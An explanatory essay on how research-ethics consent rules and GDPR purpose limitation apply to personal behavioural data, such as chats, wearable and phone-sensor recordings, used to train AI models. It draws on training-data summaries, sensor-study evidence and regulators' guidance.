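# Consent and Purpose Limitation for Personal Behavioural Data in AI Training

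## Where behavioural training data come from and what research ethics asks

Behavioural data are records of what people do or say, or of how their bodies act, such as forum posts, chats, keystrokes, movement, heart rate and brain signals. Scientists who collect these records from volunteers work under rules that took shape after the Second World War and normally require them to state a purpose, obtain informed consent (voluntary agreement by someone who understands what they are agreeing to) and say who will receive the data. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now gather many of the same kinds of records in far greater amounts, mostly from people who never agreed to their use in AI. Whether the research rules can apply to these companies, legally or morally, depends a good deal on how they obtained the data.

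The invented case of Marta, a nurse in Lyon, illustrates four sources of behavioural training data. Some years ago she described her insomnia on a public forum under a username, and a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) later copied the thread. Last spring she asked an AI assistant how to get through a run of night shifts, and she left on the setting that lets the company train on her chats. At night she wears a headband that records her brain activity and sends the recordings to its maker, which trains a sleep model on them. As a student she carried a phone that logged her calls and movements for a university study. The university has since released that dataset without names, and a laboratory is training a model on it to predict depression. This last case is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting them.

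Marta is the data subject, the person whom the data are about, on all four routes, but the routes differ in whether anyone could have asked her. The chat company and the headband maker can easily ask her on screen. She once signed a form for the university, though for a different study, and the university may still have an old email address for her. The crawler's operator has only a username for her.

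### How a foundation model uses the data

A training corpus is the data from which an AI model learns. Developers used to assemble most corpora for one job. To build a model that recognises sleep stages, for example, they collected overnight recordings, had technicians label each thirty-second stretch as waking, light sleep, deep sleep or dreaming, and adjusted the model until its labels agreed with the technicians'. The data, the training task and the use all concerned sleep, so developers could tell a volunteer in one sentence what a recording was for.

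A foundation model, by contrast, learns from broad data, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks. Its first stage, pretraining, needs no labels and no particular use. For a language model, the developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower

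−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

averaged over the corpus. This quantity is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts, computer code and the way people talk about insomnia, because all of these help it to predict.

The next stage is post-training, which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as an effort to make the model an assistant that behaves according to a written set of values. In one common method, which Anthropic explains in its notice on model training, the model produces several answers to a prompt and human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

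When a model is pretrained on a post by someone like Marta, nobody can tell her in advance everything the model will do, because developers and customers choose many of its uses afterwards. Pretraining also trains the model to predict her exact wording, by making each token of her post slightly more probable. One post usually has little effect, but models sometimes retain particular training examples and can reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Anthropic tells its users that models do not store text like a database, which describes the mechanism fairly but does not rule out memorisation. *AI system development* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, includes measures against memorisation among its safeguards.

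### What developers disclose

Much of the public evidence about how data reach general-purpose models exists because Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the obligation should help people exercise their rights, including data protection rights. Providers fill in a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a common minimum. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

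Three of these documents cover frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Google's summary covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, not the newer Gemini 4. Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages, appears in two of the three summaries.

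| Provider and model | Web pages | Conversations | Kinds of data described | Private third-party datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Text, images, audio, video | Yes, unnamed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl and its own crawler, ClaudeBot | Chats and coding sessions that users allow or report | Text, images | Yes, unnamed |
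| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Its own crawlers | Chats with Gemini Apps, with consent where the law requires it | Text, images, audio, video | Yes, unnamed |

So the first two of Marta's routes do lead to frontier systems. The companies say they filter their data. OpenAI says it tries to reduce personal information in particular, but its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* concedes that some may remain.

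Marta still could not tell from such a summary whether the training data include her own post. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin evaluated 38 summaries for AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawls, although the template asks for domains. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so an outsider cannot check the archive for a given page either. The researchers note that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and they found nothing about the scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

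No such declaration exists for the headband. OpenAI left the template's box for other kinds of data unticked, Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" beside it, and Google described nothing under it. So there is no public evidence that these language models are trained on raw signals from watches or headbands, and the declarations are some evidence that they are not. But the categories are broad. If Marta pasted a week of heart-rate readings into a chat, or a researcher posted a table of them in a public code repository, they would presumably count as text.

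The companies disclose almost nothing about old research datasets. Anthropic mentions specialised datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, two sites where programmers and researchers share code and data. OpenAI mentions scientific content and speech datasets. All three companies have obtained private datasets, which OpenAI describes only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Data from Marta's phone study could be in one of these collections, but she has no way to find out.

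The training data for specialised health and brain models are easier to trace, because developers often publish these models as research and describe the recordings they used. Apple's researchers trained a model on pulse and heart signals from volunteers in the company's Heart and Movement Study. LaBraM's developers trained their model of brain activity on about twenty existing sets of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings. Data from the third and fourth routes are therefore known to reach such models.

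Fuller disclosure is possible for general-purpose models too. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count, the Dublin researchers gave As to two developers, Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, that used the same template and are much smaller than those in the table. The three summaries in the table got C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. The researchers had found 80 summaries in all and listed 46 models that in their view lacked a required one. But the average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers' openness, fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of that fall, but training data were among the subjects companies were least open about.

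### Research ethics

The rules for research on people grew out of abuses. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted German physicians who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners, and their judgment set out ten conditions for a permissible experiment, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is the voluntary consent of the person experimented on. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and later added a requirement for review by an independent committee.

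The Association's 2024 revision of the Declaration, which uses "participants" rather than "subjects", bears directly on Marta's fourth route. It requires medical researchers to get consent for collecting identifiable data and for any foreseeable secondary use. If getting consent is impossible or impracticable, they may study stored data only after an ethics committee approves the work.

In the United States, the turning point was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service tracked syphilis in several hundred Black men from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had become standard. Congress set up a commission in 1974, and the commission's Belmont Report of 1979 derives researchers' duties from three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to, and it requires researchers to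 obtain informed consent. Beneficence requires them to assess a study's risks and benefits and to keep harm as low as possible. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who enjoys its results, and it requires researchers to select participants fairly instead of taking whoever is easiest to reach.

Getting consent is only part of a researcher's duty. Even if Marta willingly agreed to the headband maker's terms, the maker would still fail her if it kept her recordings on an unprotected server. This applies even more to web scraping, which takes whatever data are easiest to reach.

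American regulators wrote these duties into the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), the federal regulation that protects human research subjects as it defines them. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, checks a study before it starts. Sensors have strained this arrangement, according to *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (Stopczynski, Pietri and colleagues, 2014). One project the paper describes, the Friends and Family study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 25 types of signal from participants' phones. Boards are used to asking for de-identification, the removal of names and other identifiers, but the usual techniques require a finished dataset, and many sensor studies analyse data almost as they arrive. Participants may also not see why their location records need protecting.

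### Data protection law

European data protection law comes from the separate tradition of fundamental rights and applies whether or not anyone is doing research. Its central text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter on how the regulation applies to AI, stresses the breadth of this definition, which covers opinions as well as facts and includes information that is neither private nor sensitive. A public forum post can therefore be personal data.

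Whether a person is "identifiable" depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In *Breyer*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing internet address was personal data in the hands of a website operator. The operator could not name the visitor, but German law gave it a way to get the missing information from the internet provider, for instance in criminal proceedings after a cyberattack. By similar reasoning, Marta's username probably does not take her post outside the law. Deleting names from the phone study probably does not take her data outside it either, if her pattern of movements still singles her out. The GDPR covers such data, which lawyers call pseudonymised, but not anonymous data, for which the chance of re-identification is insignificant.

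Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. According to CNIL, a developer that selects training data on its own account can be a controller even if another organisation first collected them. A controller needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, vital interests, a public task or legitimate interest. Health data, which would include much of what Marta's headband records, need a further justification.

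Private developers mostly choose between consent and legitimate interest as their legal basis. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. CNIL considers it often the best basis when a company collects data directly from people who can refuse without harm. For data from the open web, CNIL says consent is often impossible in practice and points companies to legitimate interest. That interest can be commercial, but companies must show that it is lawful and clearly defined, that they cannot achieve it by less intrusive means, and that the effect on people's privacy is not disproportionate. The assessment also considers people's reasonable expectations, and CNIL notes that people who post online do not expect every kind of reuse.

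Consent therefore has a different standing in research ethics and in data protection law. The Declaration of Helsinki normally requires medical researchers to obtain consent, and a committee must approve any exceptions. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. A company that relies on another of these, legitimate interest, carries out the balancing test itself, and a regulator or court reviews the result only later, if at all.

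### Three duties to test

Stopczynski and colleagues surveyed sensor projects at universities and companies, and found that researchers often left a study's purpose implicit, defined informed consent poorly and only partly disclosed how they secured and shared data. "Often" is their judgement, because they picked representative projects and did not count how common each fault was. Still, these researchers had accepted duties to state their purpose, define consent and disclose how they handle data, and one can ask whether the same duties should apply to AI developers.

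With a stated purpose, Marta could read what a model is for before training starts. The GDPR adds purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for a stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. With informed consent, she would understand the use and could refuse it without penalty. If sharing were disclosed, she would know who receives her data and what they may do with it. Stopczynski and colleagues report that many users are comfortable sharing their habits and movements through apps, but only a minority know who receives the data.

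## What informed consent requires in sensor studies

Research ethicists usually consider consent valid when four conditions hold. The researcher has told the participant what the study involves (disclosure), the participant has understood it (comprehension), nobody has pressured the participant into agreeing (voluntariness), and the participant can leave later without penalty (ability to withdraw). One condition can fail while others hold. Before Marta carried a logging phone for her university, she might have received a full description of the study and misunderstood it, or understood it but felt pressured to sign because her own professor was running it.

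### What the Common Rule requires

In the United States, section 46.116 of the Common Rule makes these conditions duties for researchers. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires researchers to give people enough opportunity to think the study over, minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence, and use language people can understand. A consent form must open with the information most likely to help someone decide, and it may not merely list isolated facts. Researchers also may not include wording by which participants appear to give up their legal rights.

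Paragraph (b) then lists what researchers must tell every participant, and paragraph (c) adds items they must include when appropriate. The following items matter most for sensors, illustrated with a phone study like Marta's.

| Item | What researchers must tell participants | In a phone study |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | That this is research, its purposes, how long participation lasts and what the procedures are | Why the app logs calls and location, how often, and for how many weeks |
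| (b)(2) | Reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts | That location records can show where someone spends the night |
| (b)(5) | How far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential | Who can see the raw logs |
| (b)(8) | That they may refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty | How to switch the app off for good |
| (b)(9) | Whether researchers might remove identifiers and then reuse or share the data without new consent | Whether other laboratories may receive the logs |
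| (c)(1) | That a procedure may carry risks nobody can yet foresee | That later methods may extract more from the logs |
| (c)(4) | The consequences of withdrawing and how to do it | What happens to logs already collected |
| (c)(5) | That researchers will pass on new findings that might change someone's mind about continuing | That the logs turn out to reveal an illness |

Item (b)(9), the most directly relevant to AI training, requires researchers to warn participants about reuse, but participants who object to reuse can only decline the whole study. Researchers have few duties once they remove the identifiers. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the Common Rule does not cover research on non-identifiable information, and that information counts as identifiable only if the researcher can readily ascertain whose it is. An American laboratory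 that trained a depression model on de-identified phone records might therefore need neither the participants' consent nor an ethics board's approval. The Service adds that AI and the growing volume of patient-generated health data have renewed questions about the rule's protections.

Under item (c)(7) of section 46.116, researchers may have to tell participants that someone could profit from their biospecimens, such as blood or tissue, but no item mentions profit from recordings of movement or location. The section regulates how researchers present information but does not require them to check whether participants understood it.

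The rule may also come to cover less research. The US Department of Health and Human Services is considering a revision that would expand exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities", according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The statement does not specify these activities, so it is unclear whether they would include phone sensing.

### Why sensors make consent harder

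A sensor records without any action by the wearer, and far more often than the wearer could check, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire sees every question and can leave one blank. For *Using Mobile Phone Sensor Technology for Mental Health Research* (2018), Boonstra, Nicholas and colleagues programmed their phone app, Socialise, to scan for location and nearby phones 9,156 times per person over four weeks. A wristband that measures movement 50 times a second records far more, about 60 million readings in two weeks. Fuller, Shareck and Stanley argue in *Ethical implications of location and accelerometer measurement in health research studies* (2017) that participants can grasp this volume and precision only if researchers treat consent as ongoing, rather than settling it with one signature at the start.

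Researchers also cannot list in advance everything that someone might infer from the recordings. For *Understanding Privacy Risks and Perceived Benefits in Open Dataset Collection*, Lee, Kang and Lee (2022) recorded 31 types of data from 100 students, mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, for four weeks to build an open dataset for software that recognises emotions. Their app logged the distance between consecutive keys on the phone's keyboard and the time between keystrokes, but not the letters themselves. One student thought that anyone could use these measurements to work out their messages, and another suspected the same of passwords. The researchers had promised not to attempt this, but they planned to publish the dataset and could not make that promise for everyone who might download it.

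Signals also reveal more when combined. Another KAIST student refused to release his location record because it showed weekly visits to his girlfriend's home, and he imagined someone comparing those visits with his heart rate. He could foresee that risk, but when Marta signed her form, her university may have had no idea that a laboratory would one day use her calls and movements to predict depression. Researchers can warn of unforeseeable risks, as item (c)(1) provides, but such a warning gives a participant very little to weigh.

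Being monitored can itself be a burden. In *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, 23 of 24 participants said they would be happy to have a set of sensors in their homes for up to a year. The other participant, a man with Parkinson's disease and a history of obsessive-compulsive disorder, found it strange to think of a device charting his decline. He stressed that people must give proper informed consent before anyone installs such sensors. Researchers can foresee this kind of discomfort, so under a rule like (b)(2) they should mention it to participants.

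### What participants understood

Researchers have asked participants in several sensor projects what they thought they had agreed to. The four projects discussed here took place in Australia, South Korea, Britain and South Africa, so they provide evidence about informed consent but not about compliance with the American rule.

In the Socialise study, volunteers from a mental health institute's research register read about the project on a website and consented there. Of the 41 who consented, 32 installed the app and 13 completed the final survey. Of those 13, ten were comfortable with location tracking and seven with Bluetooth scanning, which detects nearby phones. Yet some did not know what the data was for. One "wasn't sure what the purpose was", and another asked, "Why collect this data?" A third participant was comfortable at first but became uncomfortable, partly because the app drained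 the battery and partly because the reason for collecting location data remained unclear.

Boonstra and colleagues infer that many participants took part without necessarily feeling informed about the reasons. Thirteen surveys are weak support for that inference, and the paper quotes only three people who were unsure. The 28 people who consented but never reached the final survey may have been more confused than the rest, or they may have been busier. The study does show that someone can read the information, agree, supply data for a month and still not know why the researchers wanted the data.

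The KAIST students had more help. They attended an orientation, signed a form that the university's ethics board had approved, and received a separate document describing every stream of data. The app also showed them which sensors were active. Before collection began, 85 students agreed to release all their data, and 15 withheld some, most often location or app use. Afterwards the researchers interviewed 26 students and reported that most had forgotten which types of data the app collected. One could not tell why so much data was necessary. Another complained that the document listed the data types without explaining how each related to emotions. Such a document is close to the list of isolated facts that the Common Rule forbids.

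However, Lee and colleagues interviewed all 15 students who had held data back but only 11 of the other 85, so the interviews overrepresent the doubters and we cannot conclude that most of the 100 forgot. The researchers also did not let students change their choice about release during the study. A student who discovered in the second week how much the app logged could leave the project but could not withhold only the location record. This may have mattered to only a few students, since their ratings of each data type's sensitivity barely changed over the four weeks.

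SPHERE, a British project, put cameras, wearable devices and other sensors into people's homes for months or years. Kennedy, Huxtable and colleagues (2021), in *"A Question of Trust" and "a Leap of Faith"*, interviewed seven of its 50 households, which had 16 members, including three small children. Every household was satisfied with the consent process, and some called it thorough or rigorous. But some participants were unsure what the equipment measured or how the team would share the data, and others had forgotten. One woman worried that the cameras would show her unwashed dishes, until a researcher showed her the silhouettes they actually recorded. Another described "consenting in theory to something that you don't quite know". Nobody recalled asking for more information after the study began.

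These interviewees were probably more trusting than most people. Five of the seven households were connected to the University of Bristol, which ran the project, and half of the households the team approached did not take part in the interviews.

### Trust, forgetting and pressure

SPHERE's participants could be satisfied without understanding much because they trusted the university. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that autonomy matters but trust appears to matter most. Boonstra and colleagues also found participants relying on the institute's reputation, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers should not accept trust as a substitute for understanding.

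Few people can inspect a sensor platform for themselves, so it is reasonable to rely on an institution that has to answer to an ethics committee. But the SPHERE participants trusted the university specifically to do health research for the public good. One said she would feel less comfortable if the team used her data for something unrelated to healthcare, because that was not what she had signed up for. Participants accepted that the university might found businesses on the research, but they objected to private companies receiving the data. A woman who called her own decision a leap of faith said she would probably have asked a company more questions. A company that later obtains such a dataset therefore cannot claim the trust that participants placed in the university.

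Forgetting may undermine consent in sensor studies, because recording continues after participants sign and they need to remember it in order to use their right to stop. By contrast, a patient who forgets the details of a consent form a year after an operation still consented to it. One SPHERE participant was aware of the cameras for about a week. The households could pause or delete recordings with an app, but they used it unevenly, and some found it hard to use. A Socialise participant mostly forgot that the phone was logging locations and, on reflection, was slightly uneasy about how easily that had happened. Designers usually aim for sensors that people stop noticing, and the SPHERE participants found unobtrusive equipment reassuring. But people who stop noticing the sensors are less likely to withdraw, whether or not they still agree to be recorded.

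The studies offer less evidence about pressure. The KAIST students rated money as their strongest reason for taking part, at 5.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.32 for contributing to science. They received about $85 for the month, which seems unlikely to have been coercive. The researchers later offered the 15 students who had withheld data about $8 more to release all of it, and three accepted. Pressure within families may be a greater concern. A girl aged between 11 and 16 in one SPHERE household found the project interesting but said she had gone along with it because everyone else was taking part. No household reported a disagreement, but Kennedy and colleagues point out that some members may merely acquiesce, possibly because they feel unable to refuse.

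### People who never signed

Unlike that girl, some people whom sensors record never get the chance to say no. Each call that Marta's phone logged involved another person. The KAIST app also logged calls and texts, but encrypted the contact's number. Socialise estimated how many people were around the participant by searching for nearby phones, whose owners had no way of knowing. It converted each phone's Bluetooth address into a fixed code before storing it, which concealed the address but still let the researchers count a phone as familiar once it had appeared on three different days.

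Cameras and microphones are more intrusive. Van Heerden, Wassenaar and colleagues (2020), in *In-Home Passive Sensor Data Collection and Its Implications for Social Media Research*, studied seven households in rural South Africa for ten days, using phone sensors, lapel cameras and Bluetooth beacons, which show when people are close together. They gathered 48 hours of audio and 30,000 images. In interviews afterwards, participants said they found the data collection acceptable and were willing to join similar studies. The main risk they identified was that a camera could capture nudity or sex, but they worried less because the family could review the footage before sharing it.

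The researchers destroyed the data after the participants had reviewed them and before the interviews. The families were therefore judging data that nobody would go on to use, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel if a company trained a model on the recordings. Review by the family also does nothing for a neighbour who was recorded while visiting.

A right to review recordings can do harm within the family. *Procedures to Select Digital Sensing Technologies for Passive Data Collection* describes group discussions in South Africa and Nepal about which devices would suit studies of mothers and children. People in both countries worried that continuous audio would record mothers shouting at children and husbands shouting at their wives. A husband who knew about the recorder might ask to hear the recording. In Nepal, people also expected mothers-in-law to listen and pass on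 what they heard. A right of review that protected the South African families could expose a woman whose husband controls the household.

Some bystanders may legally count as research subjects. The Common Rule covers any living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, which could well include a visitor's recognisable voice in someone's kitchen but probably not a coded Bluetooth address. The wearer cannot consent on a visitor's behalf, but researchers can reduce the problem by recording less. SPHERE's silhouettes hid visitors' features as well as residents', though some visitors were still uneasy while the equipment was running.

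### One study, two consent clauses

Poorly defined consent is easiest to recognise next to a better version. The two clauses below are examples for the same imaginary study, in which a university records wrist movement with an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in speed and direction.

**Vague clause (constructed):**

> We will collect activity data from your device for research purposes and to improve health technology. We will keep your data confidential and may share them with our partners. You may withdraw at any time.

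**Precise clause (constructed):**

> You will wear a wristband day and night for 14 days. It measures how your wrist moves, 50 times a second. It does not record sound or location. We will use the recordings to build a program that detects unsteady walking in people over 65. The same recordings could show when you sleep or whether your hand trembles, but we will not look for these things. Other people may one day learn more from such recordings than anyone can today. If you tick the box below, we will remove your name and give your recordings to other universities, for studies of walking and falls only. We will not ask you again. If you leave the box empty, you can still take part. Either way, we will not give your recordings to companies. You can take the band off and leave the study whenever you like. If you tell us before 1 March, we will delete your recordings. After that date we will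 have built the program and cannot remove the effect of your recordings on it. We will remind you of all this after one week.

Participants who signed the vague clause would have agreed to almost any use of their data. "Research purposes" could include studying unsteady walking, depression or the productivity of warehouse staff, and "partners" could be hospitals or insurers. Participants may withdraw, but they cannot tell whether withdrawal applies to data the researchers already hold. Under the precise clause, they know what the researchers are looking for and what the researchers have ruled out, and they can refuse data sharing and still take part in the study. A complete consent form would also need other information, such as the possible benefits and whom to contact with questions.

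Some research teams have come close to this in practice. *Passive sensing on mobile devices to improve mental health services* describes how research assistants in Nepal demonstrated the sensors to young mothers and their families and explained what each was for. They said that the location sensor would show how much a mother travelled outside the house, that they were not interested in the specific places, and that the team did not consider such travel good or bad. *Identification of Early Signs of Mental Health Disorders in Older Survivors*, published in June 2026, reports that researchers in Greece told older cancer survivors what types of data they would collect, including the power use of household appliances. They also explained how long the monitoring would last and that leaving would not affect participants' medical care. These two examples do not show how common such care is, and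 a published description of the consent process does not show how much the participants understood.

Precise wording also takes longer to read. The second clause is several times as long as the first, and two SPHERE participants admitted to skimming the information they received. Another had wanted the researcher to speed up, though she accepted that being thorough takes time. The Common Rule's requirement to put key information first is a sensible response, but someone still has to decide what is key, and participants may disagree. Several people in SPHERE wanted less of the usual leaflet material and more about how much space the equipment would take up.

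### Failures of practice and failures of the norm

Sensor research is therefore an imperfect model for AI developers, but many of its faults lie in how researchers apply a sound rule. Boonstra and colleagues acknowledged that future studies should communicate their purpose better. The KAIST document could have included a reason for each signal. Researchers can remind participants that a camera is running, and can ask them again about releasing their data once they have seen a month of it. The woman with the unwashed dishes is one encouraging example, but none of the four projects compared two ways of explaining the study to participants, so it is uncertain how much these changes would help.

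Individual consent would still have limits as a norm even if researchers did all of this. They cannot disclose an inference that nobody has discovered, a wearer cannot consent on behalf of the people nearby, and making a form more exact also makes it longer. American law has a separate limit. It exempts non-identifiable data, so a laboratory can comply fully without ever contacting the people whose recordings it uses.

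An AI company cannot justify a vague statement of purpose by citing sensor studies that were also vague, because those researchers fell short of a standard they had accepted and could have met. It is more reasonable to require whoever collects the data to limit how they use it than to require people to foresee everything a model might learn from it. The latter would be unfair, since no sensor study could meet that requirement. The researchers in the constructed study do not know what else wrist movements may reveal, but they can promise to look only for unsteady walking, and participants can object if they break that promise.

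## What purpose limitation means for data and for models

Lawyers use the term "purpose limitation" for a rule about personal data, and some scholars now also use it for a limit on what anyone may do with a trained model. A researcher can also limit their own use of data by promising, for example, to look only for unsteady walking in recordings of wrist movement. All three limits start from a stated purpose, but they bind different people.

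A study protocol, the written plan that an ethics board approves, binds the researchers who run the study to its stated purpose. Marta's university would have stated in its protocol what it hoped to learn from students' phones, and researchers who wanted to study something else would normally have had to go back to the board. The laboratory now training a depression model on the released logs made no such commitment.

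The GDPR's purpose limitation rule binds every controller for as long as the data are personal. Article 5(1)(b) requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids reuse that is incompatible with those purposes. CNIL explains that a controller must define the purpose as soon as a project starts, that people must be able to know and understand it, and that it must fit the organisation's tasks. A controller may collect only the data that the purpose requires and keep them only as long as the purpose justifies, so a vague purpose weakens both limits.

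A limit on a finished model would bind whoever holds it. If the laboratory sold its depression model to an insurer, the limit could forbid the insurer from using it to score applicants, even if the model contained nothing about Marta. European law has no such general rule, though a developer can write one into a licence.

### When a new purpose is compatible

The word "incompatible" leaves controllers some room. A company may use data for a new purpose without asking anyone, provided that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) sets out how to decide. It applies when the new use rests neither on the person's consent nor on a law that permits it, and it requires the controller to consider at least five factors:

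- (a) any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- (b) the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- (c) the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health, another specially protected category or criminal offences;
- (d) the possible consequences of the new use for the people whom the data are about;
- (e) safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

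According to the legal commentary *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, factor (a) concerns how closely the purposes are connected in substance, and factor (b) includes trust and reasonable expectations. More serious consequences call for a stricter test. But Article 6(4) does not assign weights to the factors, so two honest controllers could reach different conclusions on the same facts. The company that wants to reuse the data also runs the test.

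Data collected on the basis of consent may be harder to reuse for new purposes. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data protection guidelines for researchers, considers almost any additional purpose incompatible with the original one if the controller relied on consent. People consent to specified purposes, and it would be unfair to widen those purposes afterwards. The exceptions are a few uses that the GDPR approves in advance, and scientific research is the most important of them for AI.

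### The presumption for research

Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller adopts appropriate safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection regulators of the EU's member states, explained this presumption in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Under the draft, a controller does not have to assess the five factors when it reuses data for research, whatever it first collected the data for, or when it passes data to another organisation for that organisation's own research.

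Controllers still need a legal basis, and if the original basis was consent to something narrower, they must obtain new consent or find a different basis. For health data they also need one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent or a national law on research. The presumption does not cover moving data from research to other uses, so a company that wants to do this normally has to apply the five factors.

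Some lawyers have read the presumption less generously. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility* describes an interpretation in which Article 5 states only general principles, so researchers should still consider the five factors and what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB's draft takes the simpler, more generous view, so much depends on what counts as research.

The GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB adds that the term may not stretch beyond its common meaning, and it lists six signs of genuine research:

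- a methodical approach;
- ethical standards;
- results that others can check;
- qualified researchers who work independently;
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute something new to science.

Regulators can presume that work that has all six is research. If some are missing, the controller has to show why the work should still count as research.

Two hypothetical examples from the EDPB show what it counts as research. In the first, an AI start-up studies bias in generative models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In the second, which it does not count as research, a retailer analyses its online customers' purchases to plan its marketing and does not share the results with anyone.

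The pretraining of a commercial assistant falls somewhere between these cases. The developer employs qualified scientists who work methodically, and it may well discover something new. But it usually keeps its training data secret, so outsiders cannot check the work, and it trains the model mainly in order to sell a service. Ordinary pretraining would therefore probably not qualify, while a published study of bias in the same model might. CNIL would probably reach a similar result, since it expects privately funded researchers to show novelty, creativity, uncertainty about the outcome, systematic work and reproducible results. The line may still move, because a pending amendment would write a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time, as Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*

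The compatibility rule matters more for Marta's chats and headband recordings, which companies first collected to provide her with a service, than for her forum thread. Another of the EDPB's examples helps to show why. A research institute copies public social media posts to study a dialect, and later reuses them to build a spelling app for a second research project. The EDPB treats the dialect study as the original purpose, although the people who wrote the posts had other purposes in mind. On that approach, a company whose crawler copies Marta's thread also starts with its own purpose, so the main questions are whether that purpose is specific enough and whether the company has a legal basis.

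### Is "training a general-purpose model" a specific purpose?

In 2024 the Irish regulator asked for a common European position on AI models and personal data. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which says regulators should expect developers to give some detail about purpose at each stage, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whatever else they already know about its later use. That could include whether the developer will sell the model or keep it for itself, and whether it is mainly for research or commerce. The EDPB accepts that developers sometimes cannot determine the final use early on, but holds that some of the context should be clear even then.

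The EDPB did not say whether any particular wording would be specific enough. It also left the compatibility test out of its analysis and told regulators to assess whether Article 6(4) applies. A company therefore cannot learn from the opinion whether it may train a model on data it already holds.

CNIL's guidance is more definite. If a developer already knows what a system will be used for, that use determines the purpose of training. For example, an organisation has a specific purpose if it photographs trains with passengers on board to train software that measures crowding. For a general-purpose system, the developer must name the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee.

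The developer of a large language model could satisfy CNIL by stating that the model will answer questions, draft letters and computer code, and translate, summarise and classify text, among other things. "Development of a generative AI model" would fail because it mentions no capabilities, and "Development and improvement of an AI system" would fail because it does not even identify the type of model. Researchers may be less precise at the start and clarify their aims as the project goes on.

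So in France the phrase "training a general-purpose model" is not specific enough on its own, but a developer can fix this by adding a sentence or two. Marta would learn from CNIL's approved wording that her chats will help to train a language model that can classify text, but not that an employer might use the model to sort job applications. A list of capabilities does not determine how people will use them. The list is also open-ended, since all three of the wordings that CNIL offers as good examples end in "etc."

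Marta would learn more if developers followed CNIL's optional advice. CNIL recommends that they also name the riskiest capabilities they foresee, the functions they have excluded by design and, as far as possible, the conditions of use. A developer might then have to write that its model can infer a person's state of health from their messages. Marta might well object to that, though few people would object to translation.

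Other lawyers doubt that training can be a purpose. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out that technical writers treat machine learning as a neutral method, while the law requires a purpose that lets people foresee what will happen to their data. They divide the process into legally distinct stages, including training, validation and application, and argue that each stage may change the purpose. In one of their examples, the purpose changes when a shop collects a customer's address to deliver a parcel and later uses it to train a system that recommends products.

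Industry, by contrast, objects that a narrow reading of purpose limitation is too strict for general-purpose models. *GDPR & AI*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts that the principle works for traditional data processing but argues that a developer cannot name a general-purpose model's uses in advance, because users choose many of them later. It warns that useful applications may never emerge in Europe if regulators insist on the narrow reading. It recommends that they recognise "developing and building a general purpose AI model" as a legitimate purpose in itself, as long as developers adopt reasonable safeguards.

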